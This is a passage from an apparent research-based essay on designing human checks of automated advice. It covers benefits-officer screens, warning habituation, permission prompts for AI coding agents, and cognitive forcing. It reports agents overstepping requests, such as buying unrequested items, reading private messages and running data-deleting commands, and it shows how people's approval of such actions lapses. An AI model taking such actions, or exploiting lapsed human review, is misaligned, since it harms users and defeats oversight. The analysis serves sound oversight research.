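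The paper reported two laboratory experiments and a field experiment with a car insurer, covering 13,488 policies. Customers had a reason to understate their mileage, because higher mileage could raise their premiums. Those who signed at the top apparently reported driving about 2,400 more miles, or around 10% more, than those who signed at the bottom.

In 2020, the original researchers and two colleagues published *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty*. They ran five related experiments and closely repeated one of the original laboratory studies with more than 1,200 participants. The position of the signature made no difference. When they re-examined the insurance data, they found that the two groups' earlier odometer readings differed by about 15,000 miles on average. Random assignment should have made the groups similar, so something had gone wrong before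 anyone signed.

In August 2021, the research blog Data Colada concluded that someone had fabricated the insurance data in the 2012 paper. About as many customers had supposedly driven 40,000 miles as 10,000, and hardly any had driven more than 50,000, a pattern that real mileage does not follow. The journal retracted the paper the following month. In 2023, the same bloggers alleged that someone had also tampered with data from one of the paper's laboratory experiments.

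Moving a signature line costs almost nothing, so organisations had little reason to test it before adopting it. But the change can do harm if managers believe it has solved a problem and stop looking for something better. The insurance experiment probably seemed the most convincing part of the paper because it involved thousands of real customers, but anyone with the data could have compared the groups' earlier mileage, a basic check on random assignment. A designer relying on a single striking result should at least look for this check and for a replication by an independent team. Designers can also often run a small trial in their own office.

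The failed replications concern where people sign, so they do not show that signatures are useless. But they remove the main reason to expect officers to check more carefully if "I have examined the evidence" appears at the top of the benefits screen. The experiments were also about honesty rather than care, and an officer who has glanced at a payslip and missed the back payment can sign that statement in good faith.

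### Written reasons for AI advice

If people have to explain why they accept or reject AI advice, they may catch more errors, or they may only write better defences of the same decisions. An experiment could distinguish these outcomes by including some wrong advice, counting how often people follow it with and without a reason box, and rating the reasons separately. None of the trials above did this, so it is uncertain whether written reasons reduce errors when people use AI advice.

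In the forecasting tournament run by Chang and colleagues, the group that wrote the most persuasive justifications was less accurate than the group judged only on accuracy. This hints that a manager could be misled by judging a reason box on the quality of the reasons people write in it.

Researchers have begun to combine reason prompts with machine-learning predictions. The protocol *Machine Learning Prediction and Reducing Overdoses With Electronic Health Record Nudges (mPROVEN)* (2026) describes a trial of prompts for clinicians treating patients at elevated risk of an opioid overdose. A prompt appears when a clinician starts such a patient on opioids, orders a high dose, or combines opioids with benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives. The protocol contains no results.

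Even if these prompts reduce risky prescribing, that would not show whether clinicians can spot the model's mistakes. The prompt makes it harder for a clinician to disagree when the model wrongly classifies a patient as high-risk. If the model misses a high-risk patient, no prompt appears, so the clinician gets no help avoiding an omission error.

### Designing one reason box

On the benefits screen, a designer could have the officer type a reason in a free-text field or choose one from a menu, and could require a reason for every decision or only when the officer rejects the recommendation.

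| Design | Advantage | What could happen to the miscounted claim |
|---|---|---|
| Free-text reason for every decision | Officers have to find their own grounds | The officer may check the payslip, or may type "over income limit" |
| Menu for every decision | Quick to complete and easy to count | The officer can select "Income over limit" without looking |
| Reason only for rejecting the recommendation | Takes no time on most claims | The officer can approve the refusal without writing anything |

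A menu of reasons gives the officer ready-made justifications, which may be why the antibiotic alert did not include a menu. Menus are better suited to collecting complaints about the software, such as "wrong claimant" or "document missing".

On the benefits screen, requiring a reason only for rejecting the recommendation discourages staff from overruling the software, including when it is wrong. The antibiotic prompt worked the same way, discouraging clinicians from prescribing by asking them to justify it. The researchers in that trial wanted this effect because they were confident that the alternative was usually better. The design is tempting for the benefits screen because it is the quickest option and disagreements seem to be what needs explaining.

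Suppose the software is wrong on two of an officer's 40 claims, and the officer notices one of the mistakes. The officer has to write a reason for correctly overruling the software, but not for accepting the other wrong recommendation. A reviewer who reads the reasons will see the correct decision but no sign of the error. An officer who accepts all 40 recommendations writes nothing, so anyone who is unsure about a claim can save time and avoid scrutiny by accepting the recommendation.

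Requiring a reason for every decision removes this bias, but 40 reasons a day would take 20 minutes at 30 seconds each, and the answers would probably soon become routine. A better choice for this screen is a free-text question that appears on only some claims, whatever the officer decides. It could appear whenever a claimant's monthly pay varies by more than a fifth, and on a few other claims chosen at random. The officer should see it when they open the claim, before they decide.

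The question could be, "What regular monthly income do the payslips show, and how did you treat any one-off payments?" An officer cannot answer this properly by copying the recommendation, and a reviewer can compare the answer with the payslips. An officer could more easily answer "Please justify your decision" with a stock phrase.

An experienced benefits officer should read a random sample of the answers each week, reply to the people who wrote them, and pass repeated complaints to the software team. If the office cannot spare anyone to do this, the question might still prompt officers to look at the payslips, but they will eventually learn that any answer will do.

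## Asking for approval many times a day

People soon give stock answers to a question that appears on every claim, and they stop reading an "Are you sure?" box even sooner because they can dismiss it with a single click. Suppose the benefits screen asks the officer to confirm each refusal. The officer reads the message on the first morning, but a few weeks later clicks without reading it.

Repetition makes the message familiar, so it attracts less attention. The officer also learns that most refusals are correct, so a careful look almost never finds a mistake and "confirm" is nearly always the right answer. A new design for the box might restore some attention, but mistakes would still be rare.

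### How quickly attention fades

People start paying less attention to a repeated message almost at once, an effect called habituation. For *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned people's brains while they looked at security warnings. Activity in the brain's visual areas dropped sharply the second time a warning appeared and fell further after that.

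Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, followed 15 people over a five-day week. Each day, participants lay in a brain scanner and saw 40 security warnings four times each, mixed with pictures of ordinary software. They rated how serious each warning was while an eye tracker counted their fixations, the moments when the gaze rests on one spot.

The average number of fixations on a warning fell from 9.1 on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth, a drop of 19%. Within a day, the number fell by about a quarter of a fixation with each repetition, or about 0.76 between the first and fourth showing. Roughly half of that (0.37) returned overnight, so each day tended to start a little lower than the one before. Vance and colleagues also report that the overnight recovery shrank during the week, but their test statistic corresponds to a p-value of about 0.10, which is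 weak evidence.

Half of the warnings always looked the same. The others were "polymorphic", meaning that they changed appearance by gaining a symbol, turning red, wobbling or growing. Fixations on the changing warnings fell by about 0.20 per repetition, compared with 0.31 for the static ones. Changing the appearance slowed habituation by about a third but did not stop it or improve the overnight recovery.

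A person who looks at a warning less may still respond correctly, because they recognise it without rereading it. A second experiment therefore measured decisions. For three working weeks, 102 students downloaded and ranked three apps a day on their own phones, using an app store that the researchers had secretly built. Before each download, a message listed the permissions the app requested. The students had passed a quiz on four permissions they should refuse, such as deleting their photos or selling their browsing data. They saw fewer than five of these messages a day on average.

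| Appearance of the message | Risky apps refused at the start | Risky apps refused after three weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Always the same | 87% | 55% |
| Changing | 87% | 76% |

Habituation may not explain the whole decline. Nothing bad happened to students who installed a risky app, so they may have learned that they could safely ignore the warnings. Vance and colleagues reply that nothing bad happened to students who saw changing messages either, and they kept refusing at a high rate. But that group's refusal rate still fell by 11 points, and this kind of learning could explain some of the drop.

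Changing the message is easy and clearly helped, but three weeks may be too short to show whether the effect would last in an office job. A benefits officer would see every variation hundreds of times in a year.

*The Fog of Warnings* reports three experiments in which people who had habituated to ordinary notifications also paid less attention to security warnings. This can happen even when people can consciously tell the two apart. The effect was smaller when warnings looked different from notifications or required a different way of responding. If a confirmation box looks like a routine message from the officer's other software, such as "Your session is about to expire", the officer may therefore pay less attention to it even the first time it appears.

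### Looking for something that is almost never there

About 37% of the messages in the app store contained a permission the students should have refused. In most jobs, harmful cases are much rarer, which itself causes errors.

*Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) reports an experiment in which volunteers searched cluttered pictures for tools, an artificial version of airport baggage screening. When half of the pictures contained a tool, the volunteers missed 7% of the tools. They missed 16% when one picture in ten contained a tool, and 30% when one in a hundred did. When tools were rare, the volunteers gave up sooner, often in less time than it usually took to find a tool.

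In a 2007 follow-up, Wolfe and colleagues concluded that people could see targets just as well when they were rare but demanded more evidence before reporting one. Similarly, an officer who has confirmed 500 correct refusals in a row may notice an odd income figure but assume there is a good reason for it.

Some of these misses come from pressing the wrong key. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that when people could take back their last answer, they missed rare targets only slightly more often than common ones, which suggests that an undo button is useful. But Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) found that people still often missed some kinds of rare target even when they could correct their answers.

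The effect also occurs among professionals. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added mammograms with known results to the ordinary workload of a breast-screening clinic, where cancer is rare. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in those mammograms. When radiologists read the same images in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

These percentages do not apply directly to approval requests, which are usually a line of text rather than a cluttered picture. The change in how much evidence people demand is the result most likely to apply, because it depends on what they expect to find.

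### What a high override rate can mean

Hospital software interrupts doctors with alerts about drug interactions, allergies and doses, and doctors dismiss most of them. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found similar average override rates, from 46% to 96%.

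Overriding an alert can be the right decision, so such figures don't prove that doctors ignore warnings, although people often cite them as proof. Poly and colleagues also collected expert judgements of whether the overrides were clinically appropriate, and the share judged appropriate ranged from 29% to 100% across studies. An alert may concern a drug that the patient has safely taken for years, or, as at NYU Langone, it may reach a clinician who does not manage the condition.

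Suppose software raises 100 alerts, five of which concern a real danger. A perfect doctor heeds those five and overrides the other 95. A doctor who heeds five alerts at random and dismisses the rest without reading them has the same override rate, but heeds only 0.25 dangerous alerts on average. To tell these doctors apart, a hospital would have to know how many of the five dangerous alerts each one heeded.

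A very high override rate shows that the alerts take up a lot of doctors' attention for little benefit. That is a good reason to examine the alerts, however the doctors are handling them.

### How people approve an AI agent's actions

AI coding agents have recently made this problem much more common. These programs write software for a developer by opening files, changing them and running commands, and many ask for permission before some of these steps. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), one developer said that this defeats the purpose of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

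Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of its agent, Claude Code, accepted 93% of permission prompts. Its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. These rates are as ambiguous as the ones for clinical alerts, and Anthropic accepts that most of the requests were probably safe. Users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval, so they do object to some kinds of request, but a plan for a whole task probably also deserves rejection more often than a single command does.

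Anthropic also tested how often people caught a harmful command. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

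The decline is consistent with habituation and rarity, but repetition cannot fully explain why testers approved dangerous commands, because they approved about five out of six even early on. Some may not have understood the command, and others may not have cared because they were working in a test environment and not on their own projects. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, because it was explaining why it would replace most prompts with an automated check.

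*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) suggests that unclear prompts are part of the problem. In an analysis of 290 reports about agents and users' files, failed user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had chosen to let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files, so even an attentive user could not have made an informed decision.

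People also report a lot of quick approval in independent surveys, and they may understate it. Of the 107 practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. A third had become less careful over time, but 77% looked more closely at the agent's requests to write, delete or gain greater privileges.

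*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was almost as high, 61%, among developers who carefully reviewed the code that agents wrote. These developers may assume that they can catch any problem later in the code. They can catch a badly written function that way, but a command that deletes data may leave no trace in the code.

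Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy incident involving agents, or of a worrying practice, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Awareness may not be the cause, since people who approve freely may also run into more incidents, but the result suggests that a general warning would do little to prevent careless approval.

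As people gain experience with an agent, they seem to move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in. The Decoder reports, from Anthropic's usage data, that new Claude Code users let the agent run without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions. Experienced users do this more often but also interrupt the agent more often, although The Decoder describes the increase in interruptions as small. Watching is a reasonable way to catch an agent that is slowly going in the wrong direction, but an interruption comes too late for a single command that deletes a database.

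### What designers have tried instead

One alternative is to ask only about risky actions. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a scientific computing platform that does this. By default, agents can read logs and documentation freely and edit files inside the user's project. They need the user's confirmation to change files elsewhere or to submit a job.

Since August 2026, Anthropic has started new Claude Code sessions on several paid plans in a mode where software checks the agent's riskier actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. The user gets manual prompts again if the software blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. In the experiment with the testers, this check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands.

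In a smaller test on real cases, an earlier version of the check did worse, missing 17% of 52 actions in which an agent had gone beyond what an Anthropic employee wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic wrote that the check could make things worse for someone who reviews every action carefully, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

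Users could also set the rules in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared this with two other designs. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions involving email, travel and purchases. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

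One group of participants had to approve every action. For a second group, an AI model allowed eight actions and referred the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went too far. A third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and accessing private data.

| | Approve every action | Automated review | User's own rules |
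|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, in seconds | 142.1 | 120.0 | 128.8 |
| Excessive actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Excessive actions approved when the user was asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

The rules settled few decisions in advance, because people chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When asked, they approved more of the excessive actions than the other groups did. Writing rules may have made them feel protected, but the experiment cannot show this. Yan also assigned some later recruits only to the group with rules, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

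The results also cast doubt on the idea that people examine requests more carefully when they get fewer. The group with automated review saw almost half as many prompts as the group that approved everything, but it did not block more. But 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone, and some approvals may not have been mistakes, since a traveller might welcome a lounge pass they had not asked for.

People asked to approve every action in this experiment blocked about 60% of the excessive ones, far more than the 13.6% that Anthropic's testers caught. The people and tasks were too different for a direct comparison, but the contrast fits the research on rare targets. More than a third of the prompts Yan's participants saw involved an excessive action, and each came with a plain description of what it would do, while Anthropic's testers had to notice one dangerous command in a whole session.

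### Two hundred requests a day

If an agent asks for permission 200 times a day and the user spends five seconds on each request, the user spends about 17 minutes a day on requests. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, the user will see one harmful request per five-day week on average, and will spend about 83 minutes that week on requests. A user who caught harmful requests at the same rate as Anthropic's testers would stop one roughly every seven weeks, after spending about ten hours on requests.

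Now suppose the designer asks for approval only for actions the user cannot undo, and there are ten of these a day. The user can spend 30 seconds on each and still save 12 minutes.

| | Ask about everything | Ask only about irreversible actions |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts per day | 200 | 10 |
| Time per day | About 17 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Share of prompts that are harmful | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 50, if the sorting is right |
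| A harmful action that the software sorts as safe | The user still has a chance to stop it | It runs without anyone seeing it first |

Under the second design, the user loses the chance to stop a harmful action that the software has sorted wrongly, and such errors are likely. Yan also tested software that sorted agents' tools by their consequences, and simulated a rule against each type of action. The software failed to stop 14% of the tools that the rules should have blocked. If a designer's sorting missed harmful actions at that rate, one would run without the user seeing it about every seven weeks.

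Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how well people would have checked every request. The second design never shows users 14% of harmful actions, so it stops more harm only if their catch rate on the rest is at least 1.16 times (1 ÷ 0.86) what it would have been when checking every request. Users like Anthropic's testers would have to improve from 13.6% to about 16%, which seems achievable with six times as long for each decision. A user who already catches 90% of harmful requests would stop fewer under the second design, because catching every one they see would stop only 86%.

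Software with a wrong sorting rule will also let the same action through every time, for every user, whereas a tired person who misses one harmful request may catch a similar one later. Designers can limit the damage by logging actions that ran without a prompt and checking a sample of them. They should also count disclosure as irreversible. An agent that reads a private message changes nothing on the computer, but if it passes the information on, nobody can make it private again.

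On the benefits screen, the designer could drop the confirmation box for decisions that the officer can correct the next day without harming the claimant, and keep a distinctive one for refusals that could make someone lose their home. Showing the box only when the software's confidence score is low would be a mistake. The software that counted the back payment as monthly income may give a high score to its finding that the claimant is over the limit, and the refusal would then go through without a prompt.

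## Having users judge before they see the automated advice

A confirmation box appears after the officer has read the recommendation. A designer could instead show the recommendation only after the officer has worked on the claim and has their own judgment to compare it with.

Having users judge first is a form of cognitive forcing, which means making people think about a case before they accept advice. The idea comes from medicine, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt a doctor's quick first impression. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) contrasts these measures, which are applied while a doctor is making a decision, with courses that warn doctors about bias in advance.

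### Ways to hold advice back

The most direct method is to ask for the officer's decision before showing the recommendation. This is meant to prevent anchoring, the tendency to start from the first answer one sees and adjust it too little. An officer who has already added up the payslips starts from their own figure rather than the system's.

The software can also delay the recommendation without asking the officer for an answer first. The designer hopes that the officer will use the wait to form a view and then test the recommendation against it, but the officer can spend the time on something else, such as email.

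Another design hides the recommendation until the officer clicks a button. The officer has to decide whether they need help, which interrupts the habit of reading the recommendation before the documents. This design may also avoid annoying people, who sometimes resist advice they did not ask for.

Finally, the software can limit its advice to certain cases, such as when it disagrees with the officer's answer. This interrupts the routine of agreeing with one recommendation after another.

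All these designs assume that the order of information matters. *First Impressions* (2026) supports this for generated text. It reports that AI summaries of user reviews influenced people's opinions most when they came before the reviews, and that people often did not revise their opinions when the summaries came afterwards. But opinions have no correct answer, so the study can't show whether presenting the summaries later improved people's judgements or only reduced the summaries' influence.

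### An experiment with three designs

Buçinca and colleagues tested three forcing designs with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI system suggested replacements and explained how much carbohydrate each would save. On a quarter of the questions, it overlooked the main source of carbohydrate and suggested replacing something else.

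In one forcing design, participants answered first and could change their answer after seeing the advice. In another, they waited 30 seconds while the screen showed a message that the AI was processing the image. In the third, they clicked a button if they wanted advice. The researchers compared these with two ordinary designs that showed the advice and explanation immediately. One of the two also showed the AI's confidence when it was low. Some participants worked without any AI.

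| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Requiring people to judge before they saw the AI's advice reduced overreliance by 16 percentage points. When the advice was wrong, people who saw it immediately were 41 percentage points less accurate than people with no AI. Judging first narrowed that gap by 19 points, but people still did much worse than those with no AI.

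People caught more of the AI's mistakes with forcing, but their accuracy across all the questions hardly changed, which suggests that they did worse when the AI was right. The AI was right on three quarters of the questions, and the averages imply that people's accuracy on those was about 72% with immediate advice and 67% with forcing. These estimates are rough because the averages come from a statistical model, but a designer who looked only at overreliance would miss the possible loss of accuracy.

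The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment does not show which one to choose.

Buçinca and colleagues also report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, but the evidence is weaker than this suggests. On average, people found the forcing designs more complex than immediate advice (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale), but did not rate them significantly lower on trust or on how much they would like to use the system. The claim is based mainly on correlations showing that people who trusted or liked a system did worse when it was wrong. This could happen with any design, because people who trust a system are more likely to follow it.

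The researchers then divided participants by need for cognition, or how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. Forcing reduced the share of wrong advice that people followed from 77% to 57% among those who scored high, and from 50% to 37% among those who scored low, though the second drop was not statistically significant. Buçinca and colleagues warn that forcing may therefore widen the gap between the groups.

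But a significant result in one group and a non-significant one in the other does not show that the groups differ. Forcing also helped both groups find the right ingredient significantly more often when the AI was wrong. Results for the whole task, which included finding the best replacement, are better evidence of a gap. When the AI was wrong, high scorers improved from 2% to 11%, while low scorers' rise from 3% to 6% could be due to chance.

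High scorers were also the only group to trust and like the forcing designs significantly less. If this holds at work, the staff who benefit most from a forcing design may also complain about it most, so complaints could mislead a manager about how well it works.

### Whether a good first answer survives bad advice

Judging first is useful only if people keep a correct answer when the software contradicts it. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 150 people recruited in Spain. Participants read witness statements in three criminal cases and rated each defendant's probability of guilt as high, medium or low. All the statements in a case pointed to the same verdict.

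A fictitious AI agreed with the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the last. Half the participants saw its assessment first, confirmed or modified it, and then gave their own judgement on a separate screen. The other half gave their own judgement first and then confirmed or modified the AI's assessment.

| Correct answers in the case with wrong advice | Judged first | Saw the AI first |
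|---|---|---|
| Own judgement, with no advice on the screen | 66.2% | 36.8% |
| Answer when confirming or modifying the advice | 43.2% | 34.2% |

The people who judged first did far better than the other group until the wrong advice appeared. The number with the correct answer then fell from 49 to 32 out of 74, and their remaining lead was not statistically significant.

Only 25 of the 150 people adopted the AI's answer when they confirmed or modified it. Another 67 chose "medium", seemingly as a compromise between the witnesses and the AI. Counting how often users agree with wrong advice would miss these 67 people. A benefits officer who must approve or reject a refusal has no middle option, so it is hard to predict which way an officer seeking a similar compromise would decide.

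The second experiment had 260 Spanish speakers, nine cases and clearer witness statements. When the advice was wrong and the statements pointed to innocence, people who judged first put the probability of guilt at 18 out of 100, while people who had already seen the AI's assessment put it at 28. When the statements pointed to guilt, the two groups put it at 80 and 71 respectively. Again, the advantage of judging first disappeared once everyone had seen the advice. Of the people who judged first, 31.3% then gave correct answers in all three cases with wrong advice, compared with 29.5% of those who saw the advice first.

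The final screen may have contributed to this because people were asked to confirm or modify the AI's assessment, which made the AI's answer the starting point again. Buçinca's participants instead went back to their own answer and could update it. A designer could ask, "Do you want to change your answer?" and show the officer's figure beside the software's. This explanation is a guess, since neither experiment compared these wordings.

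Pathology experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) also compromised, making AI-assisted assessments that fell, on average, about halfway between their own initial judgement and the AI's. The AI influenced them more under time pressure, which is a concern for an officer with forty claims to finish.

### Advice on request or after a disagreement

In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) asked participants to decide whether two photographs showed the same man, a task similar to checking a passport. Participants had help from a real face-recognition model, which was right on 92.5% of the pairs.

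In one experiment, 80 people could press a key to see the model's answer, and they did so for about 27% of the pairs. When they asked for advice, they followed it more often than when it appeared automatically, probably because they asked when they were unsure. When they didn't ask, they made fewer errors on pairs that the model got wrong and more on pairs that it got right. Overall accuracy did not change significantly.

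In another experiment, 77 people always saw the model's answer but could choose whether to see a rating of how similar the faces were. They asked for the rating on 12.6% of the pairs, and were then less likely to follow the model, even when it was right. Kokje and colleagues think people requested advice when they were undecided but requested the rating when they already doubted the advice. A "More information" button may therefore attract people who already doubt the advice without making them any better at telling good advice from bad.

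In the last experiment, 86 people also used a design in which they answered first and saw the model's answer only if it disagreed with theirs. The table compares this design with showing the advice immediately.

| Share of all decisions | Advice always shown at once | Advice only after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected correct advice | 5.58% | 4.01% |
| Accepted wrong advice | 2.12% | 0.90% |
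| Made the same mistake as the model, so saw no advice | – | 1.92% |
| All errors | 7.70% | 6.83% |

The difference in total errors was not statistically significant. People did better with either design than with no advice.

Kokje and colleagues conclude that holding advice back can reduce overreliance but also leads people to reject more correct advice. That warning is reasonable across their experiments, since participants accepted correct advice less often under the selective design, which showed it only after a disagreement, than when it appeared at once. But this comparison leaves out the pairs on which participants had already reached the model's answer by themselves. Across all decisions in the last experiment, including those pairs, people rejected correct advice less often with the selective design.

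They also ended up with the model's wrong answer more often, in 2.82% of decisions compared with 2.12%. On about a quarter of the pairs that the model got wrong, the participant's first answer was the same mistake, so no advice appeared. Participants knew that they would see advice only after a disagreement, so they could infer from its absence that the model agreed, which may have made them more confident. *What's the Difference?* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which agreement with advice raised people's confidence even when it barely changed their judgement.

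When correct advice contradicted a wrong first answer, people kept their answer 41% of the time. They had some reason to be sceptical. Kokje's percentages imply that the model was right in only about 64% of the disagreements, despite being right on 92.5% of all pairs. People usually agreed with the model on the pairs it got right, so its errors made up a much larger share of the disagreements than of all pairs. Similarly, benefits software that is right on 19 claims in 20 may be right less often than that when it disagrees with an officer.

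Selective advice may also affect how people use the advice they do receive. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) found that when an AI system advised people only some of the time, those who considered themselves experts remained willing to engage with it, while others became less willing. The same design could therefore suit an experienced officer but discourage a trainee.

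### Counter-explanations when trust is high

Software could also interrupt people when they seem too ready to believe its answers. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tested counter-explanations, which are short texts on why the AI's answer might be wrong.

Members of the public answered school science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from descriptions of their symptoms. For each of 30 problems, participants gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and answered again. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

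Doctors' trust in the AI after one problem was closely related to whether they accepted its diagnosis on the next. When their trust was high, they accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses that contradicted their own, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise.

The researchers therefore showed some people a counter-explanation only after they had rated their trust above 8. At these moments of high trust, overreliance was 10 to 23% lower than among people who never saw counter-explanations, and final decisions were more accurate.

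Showing a counter-explanation with every answer helped less. On science questions with an overconfident AI, people with high trust did worse with constant counter-explanations than with none. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people read counter-explanations less closely when every answer has one, which would fit the research on habituation.

These comparisons include only moments when people reported high trust, and seeing a counter-explanation could change how much trust someone reported later. The high-trust moments in the two groups may therefore have come from different kinds of people. The groups were also small, with 30 people per version of the science task and 20 doctors per version of the diagnosis task.

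All the users were real people, but most of the experiments used a simulated AI that answered correctly with a set probability, with explanations written by the language model GPT-4o. In one experiment with science questions, the language model LLaMA-3.1 produced both the answers and the explanations. It gave a counter-explanation, if it had one, when users' trust was high and a supporting explanation when their trust was low. Overreliance at high trust fell from 56.4% to 42.4%, and under-reliance at low trust fell from 65.1% to 44.4%.

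This result is encouraging for generated text, but participants only had to choose between two answers. A person checking a generated letter or report has to find which sentences, if any, are wrong.

The method also depends on people reporting their trust after every decision. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from records of the interaction instead, such as how often the AI had recently been right. Their best estimates correlated at only about 0.5 with the trust people reported, and none of the methods was good at identifying moments of high or low trust. Their users also learned the correct answer after every problem. Benefits officers rarely find out whether a decision was correct, so their trust may have little to do with how accurate the software is.

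A pause may be simpler to add. When people with high trust in the AI had to wait ten seconds after seeing its answer to a science question, they relied less on wrong answers. People with low trust saw a ten-second message before the answer saying that the AI was thinking. This did not help them use its advice better, and the message was untrue because the AI did no extra thinking.

Delays can also discourage users. In *Worth the Wait?* (2026), users showed no detectable preference for answers that took longer to generate, and long waits made them less likely to ask more questions. The study measured preferences and continued use, so it doesn't show whether waiting helped users notice errors.

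### Putting the first answer on record

If the benefits system saves the officer's first answer, a reviewer can see what the officer decided before seeing the recommendation. Without that record, the approved refusal looks the same whether the officer made the same mistake with the back payment or never opened the payslips. If the log shows that the officer found the claimant eligible but changed the decision after seeing the recommendation, the reviewer can ask why.

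Agudo and colleagues propose a similar arrangement, in which a person decides first, the AI gives a second opinion, and an auditor or committee examines any disagreement. The person would then know that someone else might review their first answer. The arrangement would not catch cases where the person and the AI make the same mistake, because they would not disagree.

The record could also lead to what Tetlock calls defensive bolstering. An officer who knows that a reviewer will see both answers might keep a wrong first answer to avoid looking careless or easily led.

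People who commit to a judgement before seeing advice sometimes still accept the advice. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites studies in which people discounted advice that was far from their first judgement, and one in which clinicians moved towards an algorithm's estimate despite strong initial disagreement. People may change their minds more easily when they think the adviser knows more than they do.

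The experiments by Buçinca, Agudo, Kokje and Srinivasan do not separate the benefit of thinking first from the effect of having an answer on record. All of them collected first answers under at least one design, but none varied whether participants expected a reviewer to read those answers. Kokje's participants sometimes stuck to wrong answers without having to justify them to anyone, so this can happen without an audience. It is unknown whether an audience makes the problem worse.

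An experiment could separate the effects by assigning officers to three groups. The first would see the recommendation immediately, the second would first give an answer that the system deletes, and the third would first give an answer that a reviewer will read. Comparing the first two groups would show the effect of judging first, and comparing the last two would show the effect of the record. The claims should include some that the software gets wrong and some that it gets right but officers often get wrong, because sticking to a first answer helps in the first case and hurts in the second.

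Until someone runs such an experiment, a designer could ask the officer for a fact instead of a decision before showing the recommendation. This could be the question about regular monthly income suggested for the reason box. The officer would then be committed only to a figure, and correcting a figure is less embarrassing than reversing a refusal. The software could show its own figure next to the officer's, with a prompt to explain any difference. Reviewers should also make clear that they don't count a changed answer as a mistake.

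If an officer needs four minutes to work out the income on each claim before seeing the recommendation, 40 claims take two hours and 40 minutes, and the software saves much less work. An office might therefore hold back the recommendation only on refusals that could lead to someone losing their home, and on a random sample of other claims.

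## Making the evidence quick to check

A designer could leave the recommendation on the screen and make it faster to check, instead of withholding it until officers have worked on a claim. That helps only if an officer with forty claims to finish has some reason to check the recommendations.

### When a check is worth the time

Checking takes time on every claim, but it pays off only when the software is wrong and the officer notices. An officer gains by checking when:

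error probability × chance of detection × loss > cost of the check

Suppose the software is wrong on 5% of claims, a check catches 80% of its mistakes, and the officer loses 20 minutes whenever a wrong decision comes back. Checking a claim then saves an average of 0.05 × 0.8 × 20 = 0.8 minutes, or 48 seconds. A 30-second check is therefore worth doing, while a two-minute check takes longer than the time it saves.

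The officer is the one who loses the 20 minutes. A claimant might lose a home, but the officer takes that into account only if they care about it or expect to answer for it.

Accountability increases what the officer loses when a mistake gets through. For a two-minute check to be worthwhile, that loss must be at least 50 minutes (2 ÷ 0.04), 30 more than without accountability. If a reviewer examines one decision in ten and finds every mistake in it, the penalty for each discovered mistake must be equivalent to 300 extra minutes. A penalty that harsh could make officers defensive. Shortening the check to less than 48 seconds would also make it worthwhile, with no added penalty.

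Higher stakes do not help people catch mistakes that checking cannot reveal. This may be why the threat of losing money did not help Haduong and Smith's participants judge hotel reviews.

The formula leaves out the harm done when someone checks correct advice and wrongly rejects it. No one does this arithmetic at work, so the formula is useful to a designer only if people behave roughly as though they did.

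### Experiments with mazes

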